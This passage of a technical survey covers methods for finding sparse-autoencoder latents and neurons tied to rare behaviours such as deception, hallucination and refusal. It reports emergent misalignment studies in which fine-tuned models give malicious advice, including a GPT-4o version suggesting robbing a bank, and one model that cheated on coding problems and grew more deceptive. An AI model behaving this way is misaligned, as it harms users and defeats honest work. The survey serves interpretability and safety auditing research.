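They trace this to massive activations, extreme values on a few tokens. These are so large that, in the middle layers of the ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. One latent pointing along that direction could reconstruct it, but so could several that point only partly along it, if their other components cancel. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't favour either solution, so each run arrives at a different set of partly aligned latents. These latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

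The cancellation explains why these latents top the ranking. Suppose two latents point 80 degrees away from the dominant direction, on opposite sides, and together exactly reconstruct the component along it. Removing both leaves a squared error equal to the square of that component. Removing only one leaves a squared error 8.3 times as large, because nothing cancels the remaining latent's perpendicular component. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the components outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

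An auditor with an existing dictionary can leave these latents out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of latents. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training worked about as well. With an autoencoder that penalised the size of activations, instead of only limiting their number, 95–100% of the top 50 recurred without either fix.

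The problem mainly affects rankings by ablation, so an auditor is more likely to run into it when ablating a shortlist than when compiling one by mutual information. When Delisle and Tan chose latents by mutual information with a text's class, removing the dominant direction before training changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. The problem could also distort a tree built on individual tokens. In some models the massive activations fall mainly on the first token, where many of the partly aligned latents fire together, so those latents would form a tight cluster unrelated to meaning.

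Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred, about the same as before. Some of the latents that did not recur may have partial counterparts. Suvorikova and colleagues compare two dictionaries by dividing each latent's activation energy, its average squared activation, among the latents of the other dictionary that fire on the same tokens. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The comparison assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy. Treating them as the same latent would hide that almost half of the second corresponds to something else.

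Latents for rare behaviours may be among the least stable. In three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the activation energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs. A latent that fires only during deception would probably belong to this group.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a stable core of latents. They retrained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents seven times. Each time, from the latents used for the coarsest reconstruction, they carried over those that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Since they chose latents for their effect on predicting ordinary text, a latent for deception could easily have dropped out. For safety purposes,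 it would make more sense to repeat the whole screen on several dictionaries and check whether each run finds latents with similar meanings.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

An autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so by the data processing inequality, the latents together can't contain more information about a behaviour than the activations do. They could still make that information easier to find with few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope.

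For each dataset, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data, first with the latent probes among the options and then without. When training data was plentiful and balanced, the latent probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly reduced the average test AUROC.

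Kantamneni and colleagues also tested conditions that a safety auditor faces. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95% and, in a direct comparison with logistic regression, flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, latents gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings, though they helped on individual datasets. None of the tests had positives as rare as the 1% in the running example.

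Latent probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. The eight latents with the largest difference in averages included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms raised AUROC on the translated sentences by 0.024, so irrelevant latents on a shortlist can do some harm when the test data differ from the training data.

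Delisle and Tan ran a test closer to mutual-information screening. They ranked latents by the mutual information between whether the latent fired and the text's class, trained probes on the highest-ranked latents, and averaged the probes' accuracy over four text-classification tasks.

| Input to the probe | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random latents | 47.8% | 45.5% | 47.1% |
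| Top latent | 59.1% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| Top 20 latents | 75.1% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Top 100 latents | 79.0% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| Raw activations | 80.0% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The ranking works, since 20 chosen latents were about 30 points more accurate than 20 random ones. But even the top 100 were one to four points less accurate than the raw activations across the eight models tested. The top latent alone was much less accurate, which suggests that a tree that keeps only one neighbour of the label may do poorly. These tasks had up to 2,000 training examples per class, 100 times the 20 deceptive transcripts in the running example.

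Part of the gap may come from what autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in activations, but almost all of that variance lay along the dominant direction. The autoencoders left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A behaviour represented in the unexplained part would be missing from the latents.

Martin-Linares and Ling describe a similar pattern in SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders, where simple probes on raw activations often match or beat latents when labelled data is available. They think the clearest advantage of autoencoders is finding features without labels. A raw probe also gives an auditor no list of units to study. An auditor can use both methods, because the gap between a shortlist's accuracy and a raw probe's gives a rough idea of how much the shortlist has missed.

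### When recovery is provable

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions under which an autoencoder provably finds the true features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with positive weights, chosen from a total of n features whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Each feature must also be reasonably strong when it is present. The most demanding condition limits how often features occur together. For every pair of features i and j,

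(inputs containing both i and j) / (inputs containing i)

must be far below 1/√n.

They prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the features up to order, scale and splitting, since dividing a feature among several latents can reconstruct the data equally well. They also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds every feature with high probability if the feature directions are random, the autoencoder is wide enough and the features are about equally common. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

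Language features easily violate the co-occurrence condition. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S", so the ratio for that pair is 1. Independent features can also violate the condition if they are common enough. If the 65,536 latents of Morise's autoencoder corresponded exactly to features, the ratio would have to stay far below 1/256, or 0.39%. The average latent in that autoencoder fires on 0.39% of tokens, so a feature that common would reach this limit with every other feature by chance alone.

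This is especially a problem for Chow–Liu trees, because the strongest links tend to come from features that often occur together. Two features that are on together 80% of the time, like latents C and D in the earlier example, would exceed the limit by a factor of about 200. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee recovery of the pairs that matter most to the tree. An autoencoder could still recover these features, since the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but an auditor would have to check that it had.

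The requirement that features be about equally common is also a problem for rare behaviours. Chen and colleagues simulated data in which half the features were rarer than the rest. The basic version of their method recovered far fewer features once the rare ones occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version that trains groups of latents to fire at different rates still recovered many of them when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often. Deception is probably rarer still in ordinary training text, so an auditor may need to train the autoencoder on text that contains more of it.

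## Methods that allow loops, groups and hidden variables

A Chow–Liu tree has no loops, treats every unit as a separate variable and includes only recorded variables. Other methods lift these restrictions, usually one at a time, but they need more computation, more data or assumptions of their own.

### Allowing loops with the Ising model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe autoencoder latents with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i fires and −1 when it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

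p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ adjusts how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relationship between latents i and j.

To see what a coupling measures, hold all the other latents fixed and compare the four combinations of i and j. Every term without Jᵢⱼ cancels, which leaves

ln [p(both) p(neither) / (p(only i) p(only j))] = 4Jᵢⱼ.

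The coupling is therefore zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others. Covariance does not hold the other latents fixed, so it mixes direct and indirect relationships. In the earlier chain U–V–W, where each link has a correlation of 0.8, U and W have a correlation of 0.64 although they are related only through V. The couplings are 1.10 for each link and zero between U and W. A tree can also represent this chain, but an Ising model can represent a triangle or any other graph.

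For Gaussian variables, the inverse of the covariance matrix separates direct from indirect relationships in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues don't use it because latents are far from Gaussian.

The Ising model still includes only pairwise interactions. P and Q, the latents that reveal deception only when read together, each have zero covariance with the label, and the best-fitting Ising model sets both of their couplings with the label to zero. The link between couplings and independence also requires every firing pattern to have a nonzero probability. Exact copies violate this condition, as does an autoencoder that always keeps exactly 64 latents active.

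Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern, and 65,536 latents have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies together the probability of each latent given all the others. If the behaviour label Y were one of the variables, its factor would be

P(Y = yes | all latents) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(h_Y + Σ J_Yj sⱼ)]).

An auditor who wants only the label's direct links can fit just the logistic regression that predicts the label, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and skip the other 65,536 regressions. This kind of regression did best at choosing eight neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

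The regression can also keep a unit that the tree drops. In the earlier example, latent L fires on deception or negotiations, latent T fires on negotiations, and the tree links only L to the label. A regression can give L a positive weight and T a negative one, and so use the information T adds.

### Concepts spread over many latents

Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings to find groups of latents that together represent one concept. They focus on concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, or in a cycle, such as the days of the week. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. The days form a circle, and the years form a helix.

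An autoencoder could represent a circle with very few latents, because a circle lies in a plane. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. With more latents, the autoencoder may instead tile the manifold, with each latent covering only part of it. Tiling takes two forms, shattering and dilution, and the signs of the couplings help distinguish them.

| Arrangement | Latents in the group | Latents that fire on one input | Couplings within the group |
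|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the manifold's dimensions | All of them | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | A subset that overlaps with its neighbours | Mixed |

A Chow–Liu tree is unlikely to link the latents in a shattered group, for the same reason that it doesn't join the pieces of a split feature. But the couplings between them would be strongly negative, because a coupling measures how often two latents fire together relative to chance.

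Learning such a coupling takes a lot of data. Two unrelated latents that each fire in 1% of transcripts have an 82% chance of never firing together in 2,000 transcripts, and a chance below 1% in 50,000. Estimating these couplings requires no behaviour labels, so an auditor could use ordinary text and save the few deceptive transcripts for testing the resulting groups.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and added together points from four of them at a time. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents, varying the number active at once from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents.

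To find groups, they recorded each latent as on or off, fitted the couplings between latents with a penalty on complexity, and ran an algorithm to find clusters of strongly coupled latents. The algorithm ignored the sign of the couplings, so it could group latents that exclude each other. The groups matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents. With fewer, latents represented several manifolds at once, and with more, single manifolds split into pieces.

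The autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more latents than its manifold had dimensions. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

To compare ways of grouping latents, Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents most relevant to each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the concepts well, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The similarity of the latents' directions and the correlation of their activations failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, so it cannot show that fitting an Ising model is worth the effort.

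Researchers who applied the Ising method to a full dictionary found groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, which reflects measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But they call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

Groups may be more stable than single latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that the directions of individual latents matched poorly, but that the activations matched closely on inputs from a single manifold. An auditor whose shortlist changes with every new dictionary might therefore still find the same groups. None of these experiments included a behaviour label.

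### Testing for direct links one pair at a time

Anandkumar, Tan and Willsky (2010), in *High Dimensional Structure Learning of Ising Models on Sparse Random Graphs*, prove that simple tests can recover a graph with loops. For each pair of variables, their method calculates the conditional mutual information given every choice of up to two other variables. It keeps the link if the smallest result is above a threshold:

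min I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | X_S) > ξ, over all sets S of at most two other variables.

If two variables have no direct link, holding fixed one variable on each path between them removes their dependence. In a large, sparse random graph, there are almost never more than two short paths between any two variables, so fixing two variables is nearly always enough to block them. Longer paths may remain, but the proof assumes that their influence dies out, which requires c × tanh(J_max) to be less than 1, where c is the average number of direct links per variable and J_max is the strongest coupling.

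Strongly related latents easily violate this condition. Latents C and D from the earlier example each fire on 5% of transcripts and fire together on 4%. If they have no other links, their coupling is 1.48, and tanh(1.48) is 0.90. The condition then allows an average of only 1.1 links per latent, fewer than a tree has. The proof also requires every coupling to be positive, which rules out latents that exclude each other.

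When its assumptions hold, the number of samples the method needs grows only slightly faster than log n, where n is the number of variables. Its computation grows as n⁴. For 65,536 latents, that means about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take 146 years at a billion tests per second. A shortlist of 1,000 latents would take about four minutes, so the method is better suited to examining a shortlist than to screening every latent.

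Taking the smallest result also makes the method miss some dependencies. T and the label are independent when nothing else is held fixed, so the smallest value for that pair is zero and the method drops the link. The same happens to P, Q and a neuron that is useful only for cancelling interference.

*High-dimensional structure estimation in Ising models* (Anandkumar, Tan and colleagues, 2012) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its method replaces conditional mutual information with a measure of how much one variable's probabilities change when another switches on. It allows negative couplings and some graphs with many short loops. If separating two unlinked variables can require holding η others fixed, the computation grows as n^(η+2), where n is the number of variables. Couplings must still be weak enough for distant influences to fade, but not too weak, because the number of samples needed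 grows as the inverse square of the weakest coupling's strength.

The 2010 paper also contains good news for Chow–Liu trees. Anandkumar and colleagues consider the pruned version, which builds the usual tree and removes its weakest links. Under the same assumptions, plus

2 tanh²(J_max) < tanh(J_min),

where J_min is the weakest coupling, every link that remains is real with high probability, even though the full graph has loops. The left side roughly bounds the correlation that two short indirect paths can produce, so the condition makes every direct link stronger than any indirect connection. If all couplings are equal, tanh(J) must be below one half. The tree still misses the links that would close loops, but under these conditions it doesn't invent any.

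### Testing groups of latents against a label

An auditor can combine latents into groups and test each group against the label, instead of drawing a graph with one node per latent. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) does this for preference data, in which each prompt has two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers train models to favour the chosen responses, and the paper tries to predict what a model will learn from them. It groups latents to counteract feature splitting.

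One version of the method works as follows:

1. Group latents that tend to fire together.
2. For each pair of responses, measure how much each group fires on the two responses combined, and cluster pairs with similar results. These clusters represent topics.
3. For each latent, record +1 if it fires often enough only on the chosen response, −1 if only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over the group to get u.
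4. Calculate Δ, the average of u inside a topic cluster minus its average outside.
5. Rank the combinations of group and cluster by the size of Δ, keeping only those for which Δ has the same sign in both halves of the data.

Adding the two responses in step 2 prevents circular reasoning because the clusters then don't depend on which response won. Comparing with pairs outside the cluster removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses activating more latents because they are longer.

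The check in step 5 removes only half of the combinations that have no real effect, because two halves of pure noise agree in sign half the time. An auditor could add a permutation test that randomly swaps "chosen" and "rejected" within pairs. The groups and clusters would not need recalculating, because they don't use those labels.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measured how the activity of each group changed in the model's own responses. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from groups of latents that fire on the prompt, explained 58%. Its prompt clusters often covered only about 0.1% of the data, and examples that rare may have little effect on training.

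The analysis also found that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests. As predicted, the model scored lower on a safety evaluation after training on these preferences. Because the prediction came before the training, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation in recorded activations, although the experiment changed many behaviours at once.

For deception, matched pairs of deceptive and honest responses could replace the chosen and rejected ones. This would balance the label and avoid the problems of a rare one. But if a feature has split into latents that never fire together, grouping latents that do fire together would not reunite its pieces. Averaging over a group can also hide a signal, since one useful latent among nine irrelevant ones contributes only a tenth of its value to u.

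### Building a coalition for one label

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use the label to decide which latents belong together. Their method builds a coalition, a set of latents that counts as "on" whenever any member fires:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the positive examples not yet covered.
2. Add it to the coalition and mark the positives it fires on as covered.
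3. Stop when another latent no longer improves the coalition's F1, or when the coalition reaches a maximum size.

Step 1 scores latents with a version of F1 that can favour precision,

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight. Later members can add positives that the first one missed, but they cannot remove its false positives.

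Suppose the dictionary contains latent A, which fires on 16 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and 64 honest ones, and ten pieces of a split feature, each of which fires only on its own two deceptive transcripts. With F1, A scores 0.32 and each piece 0.18, so the method starts with A, which brings in 64 false alarms. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.24 and each piece 0.36, so the method starts with a piece, then adds the other nine and identifies all 20 deceptive transcripts with no false alarms. This setting would also work well for absorption, where specific latents fire in cases that a general one misses.

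However, a coalition can't express "L fires but T does not" or the mismatch between P and Q. It can also fit chance patterns. If 65,536 unrelated latents each fired on one random transcript out of 2,000, about 655 would fire on a deceptive one. Twenty of those, one for each deceptive transcript, would reproduce the label perfectly. An auditor should therefore test the coalition on new transcripts or repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. Klotz and colleagues address the problem by subtracting the score that the same method achieves with an untrained autoencoder, a baseline that rises with dictionary size.

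The method was tested on image models, using labels for 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of everyday object. For one type of autoencoder, coalitions of up to ten latents were compared on the object labels with the ten latents that had the highest individual scores. The comparison uses F1 scores after subtracting the untrained baseline.

| Latents in dictionary | Ten highest individual scores | Coalition of up to ten |
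|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule, because the simple ranking had to include all ten latents while the coalition could include fewer. Scores levelled off after about three latents. Even the coalitions scored well below probes on the raw activations, so they recovered only part of the available information.

Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. With one type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. On the object labels, a latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on tennis scenes, some with no visible ball. Similarly, a coalition for deception could be detecting negotiations instead. An auditor could check for this by editing transcripts so that only the deception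 changes.

### Adding hidden variables

These methods include only recorded variables. If three latents respond to the same unrecorded topic, an Ising model gives every pair of them a direct coupling. Latent-tree methods try to infer the missing variable. Choi and colleagues, in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, assume that the recorded and hidden variables together form a tree.

Suppose the three latents have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the hidden topic. For on/off variables in a tree, correlations multiply along a path, so the latents' correlations with one another are

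r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.63, r₂₃ = 0.56.

A Chow–Liu tree keeps the first two links, which implies that r₂₃ is 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.45. A latent tree fits all three correlations exactly, and we can calculate the first latent's correlation with the topic without ever observing the topic:

√(r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃) = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9.

With more variables, the method must identify which ones share a hidden neighbour. It uses the distance dᵢⱼ = −log |rᵢⱼ| between two variables, which adds along a path. If latents i and j are attached only to the same hidden variable, the difference dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ is the same for every other variable k. The method finds such pairs, adds a hidden variable above them, calculates its distances to the other variables and repeats.

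The structure is identifiable if every hidden variable has at least three neighbours and if linked variables are neither independent nor exact copies. A hidden variable with only two neighbours would be indistinguishable from a direct link between them. Even when these conditions hold, the method recovers only a hidden variable's position and the strength of its links, so a researcher still has to work out what it represents.

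Comparing every pair of 65,536 latents with every other latent would take about 140 trillion comparisons per round. To reduce the number of comparisons, Choi and colleagues developed a version that first builds a Chow–Liu tree and then looks for hidden variables within small neighbourhoods of it. This suits a tree whose links are not all real, because the tree is only used to choose where to search.

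A unit that mixes several hidden features violates the latent tree model. Suppose features F and G are independent, unit 1 measures F, unit 2 measures G, and unit 3 responds equally to both. Unit 3 is correlated with units 1 and 2, which are uncorrelated with each other. No latent tree can produce this pattern. In a tree, the paths joining three variables meet at a single point, so if unit 3 is correlated with both of the others, they must be correlated with each other. If units 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.9 with their feature, a tree that joins them through unit 3 implies a correlation of 0.41 between them instead of zero.

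Superposition produces many neurons like unit 3, so latent trees are a poor fit for neurons. These trees should suit autoencoder latents better, to the extent that each latent represents one feature. But even single-feature latents can violate the model if they are mutually exclusive. In a latent tree of on/off variables, the product of the three correlations among any three variables can't be negative, because it is a square. Latents for three different days of the week are negatively correlated in every pair, so the product of their correlations is negative.

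### Limiting false selections with knockoffs

A shortlist may still contain units that add no information about the label beyond what the others provide. Candès and colleagues introduced model-X knockoffs in 2016 to limit the share of such false selections. The method creates an artificial copy of each unit, called a knockoff, and selects a unit only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy.

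The knockoffs may be generated using the units' activations but not the labels, and swapping any unit with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all units and knockoffs unchanged. A shuffled copy of a unit would fail the second condition because shuffling destroys its relationships with the other units.

The researcher then scores every unit and every knockoff, for example by their weights in one regression, and calculates

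Wⱼ = (score of unit j) − (score of its knockoff).

If unit j adds no information about the label once the others are known, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false selections at or below q, the method finds the smallest t > 0 for which

(1 + number of units with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of units with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

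and selects the units with Wⱼ ≥ t.

The knockoff guarantee holds for any relationship between the units and the label. P and Q could both be selected if the score comes from a model that can use them jointly. A permutation test with shuffled labels checks only whether a unit is related to the label, while knockoffs check whether it adds information about the label beyond what the other units provide.

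In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) use knockoffs to choose neurons in image classifiers. They take the output neuron for the predicted class as the label and look for its Markov blanket in each layer. Ideally, they would work backwards, finding the neurons that determine the output, then those in the previous layer that determine these, and so on. This is too hard to compute, so they compare each layer directly with the output. They prove that the output's blanket in any layer is part of the set that working backwards would find. A limit on false selections for the direct comparison therefore also applies to the harder problem, but the method can still miss neurons.

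To test whether the selected neurons were informative, Vu and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits and then retrained it to say only whether a digit was even or odd. They grouped images of even digits by the activations of the selected neurons. The groups matched the original digits best when there were five groups, one for each even digit. In a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, they used similar groups to find 150 positive predictions of which only 36.7% were correct, compared with 60.6% overall. These results show that the selected neurons are useful, but not how many of the selections are false.

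Knockoffs can miss relevant latents when there are only a few. When q is 10%, the method selects either no units or at least ten, because the 1 in the formula makes the ratio at least one over the number selected, even when there are no negative values. If only two or three latents are directly related to deception, the list will usually be empty.

The method also rejects exact duplicates. If latent A has a copy, the two must still always agree after A is swapped with its knockoff, so the knockoff has to be identical to A. A then never scores higher than its knockoff, and neither does the copy, so the method selects neither. The usual remedy is to merge very similar units before creating the knockoffs. Vu and colleagues also merge neurons, but only after selecting them. Their proof assumes that the Markov blanket is unique, which is false when there are duplicates.

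Knockoffs are hard to use here mainly because creating valid ones requires the joint distribution of all the units. For Gaussian variables, the averages and covariances are enough, but latents are not Gaussian, and 2,000 transcripts are too few to estimate 2.1 billion covariances reliably. Creating knockoffs doesn't use the labels, so unlabelled text can help if its activations are distributed like those in the labelled transcripts. A Chow–Liu tree could model the joint distribution, since it is easy to sample from and its links don't have to represent real connections. The limit on false selections would then depend on how closely the tree approximates the true distribution.

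## What screens for safety-relevant behaviours have found

Researchers have screened language models for several harmful or unreliable behaviours, and some have tested their shortlists by intervening on the model. They mostly scored units by differences in average activation, by probes, or by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate a unit's effect on the output. None of the screens below used mutual information.

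### Latents behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When someone asked one such version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for the latents responsible, using an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer. Their screen had three steps:

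1. They ran 44 prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and ranked latents by how much their average activation rose.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one, adding the latent's direction to the activation at every token.
3. For the latents that produced the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

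Adding any of these ten latents made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters. It ranked only tenth by change in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. A shortlist of 50 would have contained two of the ten, and a shortlist of 100 would have contained four. The change in activation was useful for discarding most of the dictionary but a poor guide to which latents mattered most. Nobody steered the latents outside the top 1,000, some of which may also be effective.

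The change in the toxic persona latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

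Of these screens' results, this is the closest to a finding about deception, and it is only an association. The LessWrong post on concealment compared latents on deceptive and honest text, but its model had not written that text. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew what behaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and they could compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning.

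Their ranking covered only latents whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, examines the 1,000 whose activation fell most. Increasing the activation of some of these restored good behaviour in misaligned models. Increasing the one that fell most, which is associated with the assistant's usual tone, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. But suppressing the best of these latents in the original model caused little misalignment, so a test of only whether a unit can induce the behaviour would have missed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also steers in both directions, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

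### Using the shortlist during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a similar screen to prevent emergent misalignment. They took the 250 latents whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most, out of about 131,000 in an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. They then chose 20 of those that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice again, this time penalising any movement of these 20 latents in the harmful direction.

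Without the penalty, 40% of answers to new prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little effect on coherence, and a strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the layers after the penalised one were also frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence.

Choosing the latents with steering tests made a large difference. Penalising 20 random latents did nothing, and penalising the 20 whose activation changed most helped only partly. Penalising the 20 latents from the financial model also reduced misalignment by an average of 93% when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned on bad examples from six other domains.

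The 29 test prompts did not overlap with the 44 used to choose the latents. The penalty worked somewhat better on those 44, as expected, because the latents were chosen using them. Two language models judged the answers. One had also graded the answers used for selection, so the other's agreement is stronger evidence.

### Attribution instead of activation

The latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimate each latent's effect directly. For a prompt and a particular completion, the attribution of a latent at one prompt token is

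δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction and g is the gradient of the completion's log-loss. This approximates how much the log-loss would rise if the component along d returned to its average.

If that component is 3 units above average and each extra unit lowers the log-loss of a misaligned completion by 0.2 nats, the attribution is 0.6 nats. Removing the excess would then cut the completion's probability by about 45%. A topic latent that is 5 units above average but doesn't affect the completion has an attribution of zero.

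Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled 35 pairs of completions from a misaligned model, each pair containing one misaligned and one aligned response to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model inappropriately validates a user's beliefs. One latent, which fires on heated political argument, ranked first for both behaviours.

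Part of the difference may come from the data, since the activation ranking compared two models and the attribution ranking compared responses from one. But these pairs of responses could not have been used to rank latents by mutual information. Both responses follow the same prompt, so each latent's activations on the prompt tokens are the same for both, and their mutual information with the label is zero. Only the gradients differ, and they contain information about the model's computation that recorded activations lack.

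### Hallucination and refusal

*NeuroActiSep* screens every feed-forward neuron in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, recording each neuron at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. To score a neuron, it subtracts the input to the neuron's gate from the neuron's output and averages the result separately over hallucinated and truthful cases. It then multiplies the difference between the two averages by the length of the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on roughly 4,000 neurons.

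| Neurons used | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The score clearly separates informative neurons from uninformative ones, but random sets of neurons do slightly better than the top-ranked ones, probably because the high-scoring neurons are redundant with one another. The signal is widely spread, like the falsehood signal that Gurnee and colleagues found.

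Selection helps when the probe can use only a few neurons. On trivia questions, selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. A probe on 16 selected neurons beat one trained on the whole final residual stream. On questions about common misconceptions, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never appeared for Qwen. These comparisons are fairly demanding because the neurons were selected using a different dataset. The study did not intervene on any neurons, so the comparisons test only prediction.

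Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did intervene. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. Kazei trained a probe to distinguish upcoming refusals from confabulations (confident wrong answers), then ranked 32,768 latents in three ways: by encoding the probe's direction with the autoencoder, by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, and by the difference in activation between refusals and wrong answers.

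Only latent 2191 was in the top eight of all three rankings. It is associated with the opening words of a typical refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering with it changed the model's most likely next token to a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested. But only about a third of the full responses were refusals, and the model often went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to start with those words had the same effect, so the latent controls how the response begins.

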